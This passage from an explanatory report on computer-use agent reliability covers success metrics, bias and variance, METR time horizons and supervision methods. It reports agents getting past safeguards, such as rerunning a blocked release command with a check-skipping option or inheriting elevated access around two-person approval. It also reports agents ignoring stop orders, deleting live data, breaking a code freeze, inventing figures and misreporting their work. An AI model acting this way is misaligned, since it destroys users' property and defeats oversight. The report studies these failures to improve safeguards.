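where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Pass^k is the average of this figure over all tasks. For a task that succeeded in eight of ten runs, the figure is 80% for one run, 28 ÷ 45 = 62% for two, 56 ÷ 120 = 47% for three and zero for all ten.

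Pass@k rises as k grows and pass^k falls, so the same agent can look excellent or poor depending on which one a developer reports. Pass@k is the better guide for someone who can try several times and keep the best result, while pass^k matters more to someone who wants an agent to pay the bills every month.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to file 100 invoices and files each one correctly 99% of the time. The job fails if any invoice is left misfiled. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect result is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of the invoices stay misfiled on average, and the chance of a perfect result rises to 0.995^100, or about 61%.

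Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks of short tasks hide this effect. On a test with one step per task, the same improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

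This arithmetic underestimates reliability in one way, because many errors do no harm. Most missed clicks, for example, add only a step or two to an agent's task. But it may overestimate how often agents repair their errors, since the agents that Hu and colleagues tested repaired far fewer than half of the errors they had already missed once. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, and it greatly affects what an average success rate means.

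### Do the same tasks fail every time?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, and a user gives it the same task eight times. If every task has an 80% chance of success and the runs are independent, all eight runs succeed about 17% of the time (0.8^8). But if the agent always completes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, all eight runs succeed 80% of the time.

In one of many intermediate cases, an agent always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds at the other half 60% of the time. Its average is still 80%, and all eight runs succeed for about 51% of tasks.

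The difference affects what a user can do about failures. Retrying usually fixes a random failure, since only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks would fail twice, but any run can fail, so the user has to check them all. Retrying doesn't fix systematic failures, but the user can learn which tasks the agent can't do and stop giving it those.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each of three agents three times on every OSWorld task. The last column below, calculated from their averages, shows what would happen if every task were equally difficult and the runs were independent.

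| Agent | Average success | All three runs succeeded | Expected if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

If the same tasks had failed every time, the second column would match the first. For all three agents, the second column is closer to the first than to the last, so the failures were more systematic than random. But Claude's score still fell nine percentage points from the first column to the second, and Kimi's fell 15, which is a lot for a user who needs the same result every time. Stronger agents that have appeared since may be more consistent.

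*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports that in one category of task, 11 of 13 agents didn't complete a single task correctly on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of tasks. In another category, GPT-6 Astra completed each task either on all three attempts or on none, so retrying a failed task would not have helped.

### Why does the same agent succeed once and fail the next time?

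A language model usually picks each word partly at random, which could make its results vary between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned this randomness off for three small open models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Each model's share was still lower than its average success rate. Small differences in the computer's behaviour can still change the course of a run.

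Unclear instructions were a more consistent cause. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5 completed 57.6% of them in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Claude's rate rose from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%. If the instructions don't specify whether to save a document as a new file, an agent may do so in one run and overwrite the original in the next.

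These gains probably overstate what an ordinary user could achieve by writing more carefully. The rewritten tasks drew on the program that scored the results, so the agents learned from them what the test would check. Some attempts originally scored as failures may have been sensible readings of a vague request.

Agents also choose different plans for the same task, and some plans fail more easily than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues extracted a plan from each agent's earlier runs, refined it once and gave it back to the agent. In agents that already had the clearer instructions, this raised GPT-5's rate from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's rate fell from 67.3% to 66.2%, perhaps because Claude often works through code, which makes its runs harder to summarise.

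Much of the inconsistency thus comes from how agents interpret and plan a task rather than from misplaced clicks. An unreliable agent often makes a mistake, in the sense used earlier, in one run but not in the next.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a more precise way to separate systematic from random error. For numerical results, they measure error as the average squared distance from the right answer, and split it into two parts:

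error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from each other.

Suppose two agents each have to order ten trophies. The first orders nine in every run, while the second orders nine in half of its runs and eleven in the rest. Both are off by one every time. The first agent has a bias of −1 and no variance. The second agent's average order is exactly ten, so it has no bias and a variance of 1. Averaging many orders would remove the second agent's error but not the first's.

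Error on tasks that either succeed or fail can also be split into bias and variance, by scoring success as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent succeeds at each task 80% of the time, its average score is 0.2 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.16, which is 80% of the total error. If the agent always fails a fifth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest, all of the error is bias.

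Both slips and mistakes can be systematic or random. The unconverted coordinates described earlier are a slip that causes the same miss every time, which is pure bias. An agent that reads a vague instruction differently in each run makes mistakes that are partly variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) to ask whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They measured the share of error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". An error-incoherence of 0 means that a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 means that its errors are entirely inconsistent.

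One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate on average.

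The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In an artificial task where models had to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger.

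Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as errors become rarer. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has 1 of each. The larger model's error-incoherence is 50% instead of 20%, even though its variance is half as large.

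Long attempts may also be a result of inconsistency rather than its cause. An agent that makes a mistake needs extra steps to recover, so runs with mistakes will tend to be longer.

The tests could reveal little about wrong goals, because nearly all of them had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what developers trained the models to do and what the developers wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it could come to cause most of the errors in more capable systems.

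Varied behaviour can serve a constant goal. An agent that always tries to look finished, whether or not it has done the work, might invent different figures in each run. The differences would count as variance, although the agent's goal never changed.

Even if the prediction about future AI is uncertain, the evidence about length is useful to people who rely on computer-use agents, because it suggests that long runs are less predictable than short ones. The usual way to reduce variance is to average several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average several bank transfers, or take back an email it has sent and try again.

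### Does the chance of failure depend only on length?

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It gives agents software tasks and times skilled people on the same work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

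Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that connects the two. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, again in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

success = 0.5^(t ÷ 50% horizon)

If a task were a chain of small steps that all had to succeed, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, would be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.322, or about a third, of its 50% horizon.

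Ord's rule doesn't fit Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, very well. METR estimates the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, so its 80% horizon should be at least 5 hours and 9 minutes under the rule. METR's estimate is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which makes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at most 0.19. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

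Other models show a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's rule predicts they would be about three times shorter.

One possible explanation, which Ord mentioned in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Each task follows Ord's rule exactly, but together they give a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. This happens because the agent often fails the difficult tasks even when they are short, while it still completes many of the easy ones when they are long.

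There is good evidence that an agent that fails a task of a given length tends to fail that same task again, while it may complete another of the same length every time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often all of an agent's runs on a METR task had the same result. If success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, this should have happened about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time.

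### Do agents become safer as they go on?

Another explanation is that an agent's risk of failure changes during the task. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his suggestion of a constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

success = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk, and k determines how the risk changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's original rule, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For AI agents, k was around 0.6, which would put the 80% horizon at 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply a k of about 0.69 if its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

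However, a low k doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve, even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. The curve has only one success rate for each task length, which isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice in a row should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task once. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the risk falls during a task, completing the one-hour task twice should be less likely than completing the two-hour task once, and if the risk rises, it should be more likely.

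Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in an older set of data, the results pointed to a rising risk. The evidence was weaker in a newer set, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also relies on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as one about the mix of difficulty. Even if these hold, a k above 1 could mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time, rather than that an agent gets worse as it works.

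It may also be wrong to think of a task as a series of chances to fail. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task more like the rating of a chess opponent. A longer task is a stronger opponent, and the agent wins or loses the match as a whole. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is

success = 50% horizon ÷ (50% horizon + t)

The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, or four hours for Mythos Preview. This is closer to METR's estimate than the result of Ord's original rule, although the formula has no term for risk per minute.

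These explanations matter most to users who need very high reliability. The table below estimates the longest task Mythos Preview could complete 99% of the time, assuming a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The last two curves also use METR's estimate for the 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses | 3 h 6 min | 4 min |
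| Flexible curve, with k = 0.69 | 3 h 6 min | 2 min |

These figures are all too uncertain to plan around. The last two curves match exactly at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. For the models Ord discussed, the difference was a factor of 20, and he called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Finding out which curve is right would take a great many runs on short tasks.

### How people's success falls with length

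Ord's 2025 article also covers METR's data on people, whose success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than Ord's rule predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had been constant, as the rule assumes, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors. This would fit the office workers who caught most of their own errors, though software development is a different kind of work. He also pointed out that METR's human results combine people of different ability. If each person had a constant risk but some were much better than others, the best would account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the combined curve would flatten in the same way.

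With the flexible curve, k is 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Taken literally, a k of 0.37 means that people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would have an 80% horizon of only four minutes. That seems low for skilled professionals, so the curve may partly reflect the mixture of people and tasks.

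### When one error leads to another

The risk of failure could rise during a task if errors made further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models made more errors when their context already contained errors from earlier steps, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning".

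This effect resembles the goal drift described earlier, in which agents seemed to continue the pattern of their past behaviour. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a history full of errors may make another error more likely. People can also do worse after an error, but for different reasons, such as being flustered.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect, which is encouraging because most computer-use agents now do this. But developers who turn reasoning off to save time may lose some of that protection.

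The 61% estimate for the 100 invoices doesn't account for self-conditioning. If the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder and then moves it to the right one, the error is still in the agent's history. If such errors raised the risk per step from 0.5% to 1% halfway through the job, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.995^50 × 0.99^50, or about 47%.

This could also help explain why long runs are less consistent. Two runs that differ only in one early error would have different histories from then on, and the run with the error would be more likely to go wrong again. Hägele and colleagues didn't test this explanation or prove any other mechanism for their result.

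### Four sides of reliability

All of these measures count failures, and none of them records how bad a failure is or whether anyone could have seen it coming. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows a broader definition from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill. It has four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way each time under the same conditions;
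- robustness, or whether it copes when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

An agent can do well on one aspect of reliability and badly on another. The agent that invented figures for bills it couldn't read may have done so every time, which would make it consistent but not predictable.

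The article also argues that making agents more capable doesn't automatically make them more reliable. The OSWorld results support this only in part. Claude had the highest average of the three agents and was also the most consistent. But when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer between runs, the share of tasks Claude completed every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The share for Kimi, the weakest of the three, barely changed (35.7% and 35.5%), perhaps because Kimi was already so inconsistent.

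Safety needs its own measure because some failures do far more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Suppose one agent fails at 50 tasks out of 1,000, and its user loses ten minutes to each failure. Another fails at five, but one of those failures deletes a project that takes 100 hours to rebuild. The second agent is ten times as reliable by the usual count, but its user loses at least 12 times as much time.

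If an agent destroys something valuable once in 5,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance (0.9998^1,000) of missing it. The review therefore recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. An agent that ran `rm -rf` on a folder that happened to be empty would pass a test of the result, but the dangerous command would be in its log.

### Why a second copy is a weak check

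A natural response to an unreliable agent is to have a second agent check its work. If each agent misses 10% of problems, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. But if they always miss the same problems, 10% will still go unnoticed.

Two copies of one model are far from independent. They have the same training, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge and are likely to read an ambiguous instruction or a crowded screen the same way. If the program that runs them converts coordinates wrongly, it does so for both. The copies differ mainly in their random choices, so a second copy is much better at catching random errors than systematic ones.

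In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of a web page, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice, working from the screen. It passed 52.5% of them in each run, but the result changed for 17.3% of the tasks. It failed 132 tasks in the first run and failed 108 of those again in the second. If the two runs had been independent, it would have failed only about 63 tasks twice.

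A second run succeeded at 24 of the 132 tasks that the first had failed, or fewer than one in five. It also failed at 24 tasks that the first had passed, so a user who got two different results would still have to work out which was right. An agent can fail a task twice without making the same error, and checking finished work may be easier than doing it. Even so, the overlap in failures shows that two runs of one model are far from independent.

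Using a model from another developer helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

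If three forecasters make errors of similar size, the variance of their average error is (1 + 2r) ÷ 3 times a single forecaster's, where r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging three forecasts removes 53% of the variance when the correlation is 0.2, as among people, but only 15% when it is 0.77, as among the models. Those were older models making forecasts, and errors in operating a computer could overlap more or less than that.

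As models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. This happened more often when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

How well a checker catches errors also depends on what it reads. A copy that receives the first agent's full history also receives its errors, and self-conditioning could make it more likely to repeat them. In the stock-trading tests, some newer agents drifted further from their goal after taking over the transcript of an agent that had already drifted. A copy that starts without the history avoids this problem but still has the same training. If the first agent miscounted the award categories because of the document's layout, a fresh copy that reads the same page may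 well count nine again.

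## What supervision catches these errors?

A second copy of an agent tends to miss the same errors as the first, so users need other protection. A person can watch the agent, and the computer can limit what the agent can do or keep a way to undo its actions. Which of these helps depends on the type of error.

| Error | What helps | A case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Undo, and a block on the most dangerous targets | The home folder in a list of deletions |
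| Lapse | A program that sends the instruction again with every request | The OpenClaw inbox, described below |
| Mistake | A look at the real state of the computer before acting | Gemini CLI's missing folder |
| Violation | Withholding the permission to do what the user has forbidden | Replit's code freeze |

A check that doesn't suit the error can do harm by giving people false assurance. Asking an agent "Are you sure?" might catch a slip, since the model can compare its command with its plan. It is much less likely to catch a mistake, because the plan itself is wrong. If the plan wrongly treats a folder as empty, the agent will probably answer yes, but listing the folder's contents would show the error.

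### Norman's rules for designers

Two years after his paper on slips, Norman turned his findings into advice in *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error* (1983). A system should show its current state clearly and behave consistently. Commands that do different things should look different. Actions should be reversible where possible, and serious actions that can't be reversed should be hard to carry out.

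The advice to make actions reversible transfers best from people to agents, because undo works whatever caused the error. Interface consistency also matters, since agents did much worse when Bai and colleagues made certain buttons respond only to a double click.

Feedback helps an agent only if it reaches the model. At the command line, an agent cannot see what is in a folder until it lists the contents, so developers have to make it fetch the current state just before any step that depends on that state. It is also harder there to make harmful commands look different from harmless ones, since `rm -rf` deletes a home folder the same way it deletes a test folder.

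Making dangerous actions hard to carry out works less well for agents than for people. An extra dialog box gives a person time to notice a slip, but an agent may treat it as one more step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command to release new software failed a safety check, and which then reran the command with an option that skipped the check. An obstacle prevents this only if the agent cannot bypass it.

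### Which errors can be undone?

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes a small test that sorted errors by whether the user could reverse them. OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

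- an email to the wrong person;
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk;
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- the wrong item in a food delivery.

The tally doesn't separate slips from mistakes. The email may have gone to the wrong person because of a stray click or because the agent confused two contacts. But for someone deciding which actions to supervise, it matters more whether the email can be recalled.

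OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and estimates that this cut the risk by about 90%. If the reduction applied equally to the five serious errors, they would fall from one in 20 tasks to one in 200. Someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day would still see one about every three weeks. The test found only five such errors, so the true rate could easily be half or double this estimate.

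The agent also has to recognise when to ask. In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI later reported 94% for a newer version, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. The NZ Herald reported that when a journalist told Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen without asking, for $13.19, or about $31 with the tip and fees.

### Do people read what they approve?

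Confirmation requests protect users only if users read them. For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9%.

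In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one of Claude's permission requests with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout. But part of that decline could be an illusion if the people who saw the most requests had clicked through quickly from the start.

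Requests for approval add up quickly. Anthropic found that each user prompt sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People seem to examine rarer, larger decisions more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though they may often have disliked the approach rather than spotted a danger.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for the point that the better an automated system works, the less prepared people are to take over from it. The paper gives the example of a Tesla driver who died when his car, in Autopilot mode, hit a truck. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite 13 warnings.

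The request that Nick Davidov approved mentioned only temporary Office files, so reading it more closely might not have saved the Davidovs' photos. The photos would have survived if his approval had applied to an exact list of files and the program had blocked all other deletions.

Agents could make fewer requests by asking only about actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model judged that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible, which would mean one request for every 125 actions. However, models misjudge what can be undone, as Replit's agent did when it ruled out a rollback that worked.

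### Can an automatic check replace approval?

In Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, another model reviews the agent's riskier commands before they run. The reviewing model reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect the review.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught six of those it let through, so adding human review at that level of attention would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

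An earlier test used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

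The check also has trouble catching errors that come from an agent's false beliefs, because it doesn't see what earlier commands returned. If an agent mistakes a user's folder for a misplaced backup, deleting it may look like routine cleanup. Anthropic has since given the check some facts about the computer, such as whether a project contains unsaved changes that a command would discard. The company still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

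In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams. The published tests cover only Claude Code, so it isn't clear how well the check protects someone sorting photos or email.

### Can a person stop an agent in time?

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approval and interrupt more. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but people who don't check each step beforehand also have more left to correct. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much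 (17%).

Interrupting an agent works only if the agent stops. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the agent's history, and it lost her instruction in doing so.

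The agent started to clear out emails from before 15 February that weren't on its list of ones to keep. Yue was following on her phone:

- At 6:00 pm, she asked what it was doing.
- At 6:01, she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02, she told it to stop and not do anything.
- At 6:03, she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept going, so Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ended every process there. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction.

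If Yue's explanation is right, the deletion was a lapse rather than a violation. The published messages don't show why the agent failed to stop. The program may have held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing. If the model received them and carried on, continuing was a violation.

The emails may have been recoverable. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the commands in Yue's screenshot moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

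Yue's trial run had been sensible, but a small inbox couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only when the history gets long. Her messages could work only through the model, whereas ending the process works whatever the model does. A stop button should therefore end the process, and users should be able to reach it from wherever they give instructions.

Even with a good stop button, a person may be too slow to prevent damage. Someone waiting for a signal can press a button in about a quarter of a second. In that time, the cleanup script that followed links into a live project would have deleted roughly 135 more files. Someone watching an agent takes longer, because they must first understand what is happening and decide that it is wrong. Yue, for example, was still typing after three minutes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and its backups took about nine seconds.

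### What 695 incidents have in common

The incident with Yue's inbox is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues collected from two public databases. They checked each case against its sources and sorted the failures into 12 categories; some incidents fall into more than one. They also recorded whether a person took part at each step (low autonomy) or the agent led the work (high autonomy).

| Stage | Failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
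|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear who or what the agent is | 88 | 25 |
| During the work | Unclear where information comes from | 224 | 40 |
| During the work | User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| During the work | User can't easily limit or redirect it | 81 | 36 |
| During the work | Agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices in time | 152 | 38 |
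| After an error | No time to step in | 60 | 54 |
| After an error | Attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| After an error | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Old permissions reach too far | 44 | 28 |
| Over time | User becomes dependent | 54 | 5 |

People had no time to step in during 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), compared with 6 of the 453 others (1.3%). The difference is consistent with how fast agents act, but Wang and colleagues warn that their data cover only publicly recorded incidents and don't measure how often each failure happens. Their definition of an agent is also very broad, and many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots or smart speakers, which don't operate a computer for anyone.

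Their main conclusion is that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. Approval can fail because the agent skips the step or because nobody required it before the action that mattered. An agent can also inherit a person's exemption from approval. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, and the service was down in mainland China for about 13 hours.

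PocketOS had a similar weakness. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete the company's live data. A token limited to domains would have stopped the deletion, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The same reasoning applies to the freeze that Jason Lemkin ordered in his prompts to Replit's agent. A ban in a prompt is text for the model to weigh along with everything else. Removing the agent's permission to write to the live database would stop it from changing the data even if the model lost, misread or disregarded the ban.

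When people in these incidents regained control, they usually did so from outside the conversation. Yue used another computer. In an older case, neighbours called the police about a smart speaker playing loud music at 2 am, and the officers entered the flat and unplugged it.

### What users do after a failure

The public databases favour dramatic cases. For a view of everyday trouble, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that handled a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups:

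- running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early (29.0%);
- departing from instructions or from an agreed plan (26.8%);
- giving a false account of its work, its tools or its sources (17.3%);
- overstepping its authority, or asking for permission too often (15.7%);
- flattery, overconfidence and similar behaviour (6.8%);
- exposing private information (2.5%);
- passing a test while missing its point (1.9%).

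Mittal and colleagues left out cases in which the agent couldn't do the task, so the list provides little information about missed clicks. Most of the posts also come from programming communities.

Seventy-three experienced users then read descriptions of these failures, and each rated five categories. The failures they rated most serious were also those they expected to be hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). This would mean that supervisors are more likely to miss the most serious failures, but unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation. People who had never encountered a failure tended to rate it as more serious, and often as harder to notice, than people who had.

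Mittal and colleagues also asked what people had done, or would do, after each failure. One participant discarded the agent's changes and redid the work by hand. From then on, the participant set explicit limits for each task and reviewed the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Users often checked work manually after false reports and tightened permissions after an agent overstepped its authority.

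The most common long-term remedy, at 36%, was to change the instructions. This makes sense when the original request was vague, and clearer instructions did make agents more consistent in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests. But it does little to prevent lapses and violations, which can happen even when the instruction is clear, as Yue's was. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions than those who had experienced one, perhaps because setting up permissions takes more effort than adding a sentence to a prompt.

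Mittal and colleagues recommend that agents offer a "dry run", a preview of the whole job before they act. The user then makes one larger decision instead of dozens of small ones.

### A plan for tidying a photo folder

Suppose a family wants an agent to sort 20,000 photos by year and remove duplicates. The photos are about 5 MB each, or 100 GB in total. The times below are rough estimates for an ordinary home computer.

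1. **Copy.** The user copies the folder, and the agent works only on the copy. At 100 MB per second, this takes about 17 minutes, mostly unattended, and 100 GB of free space. It has to be a real copy and not a folder of links to the originals. A command like the one that deleted the Davidovs' photos would then destroy only the copy. The family has to add any new photos to the sorted folder later.

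2. **Dry run.** With permission only to read, the agent lists where each photo would go and which ones it would remove. Suppose it proposes 600 removals. The user opens 60 of them at random, at ten seconds each, which takes ten minutes. If 30 of the 600 are wrong, the chance of seeing none of them is only about 4%. If six are wrong, it is about 53%, so the sample will catch a faulty rule but can easily miss a few odd errors. The dry run should cover the whole folder, since a small test may hide problems that appear only in a long job.

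3. **Limited permission.** The agent now gets a separate account on the computer that can change the copy but not the original. A simple script carries out the approved list and moves unwanted photos to a folder called "To delete". Setting up the account may take half an hour the first time. An account that can move files can usually delete them too, so the ban on deleting within the copy is only an instruction. This is why the original has to be out of reach.

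4. **Check.** A file-comparison tool calculates a fingerprint from the contents of each photo and confirms that every original is still somewhere in the copy, including "To delete". It has to read 200 GB, which takes about 33 minutes, plus five minutes of the user's time. The check would reveal photos that had overwritten one another, as happened with Gemini CLI. It works only if the agent moves and renames photos without editing them. An existing tool is safer than one the agent writes, which might repeat the error it is supposed to find.

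5. **Delayed deletion.** The family uses the sorted photos for a month before the user deletes the original folder and "To delete" by hand. This takes five minutes and ties up the extra 100 GB until then. It gives someone time to notice a missing picture that the sample didn't include.

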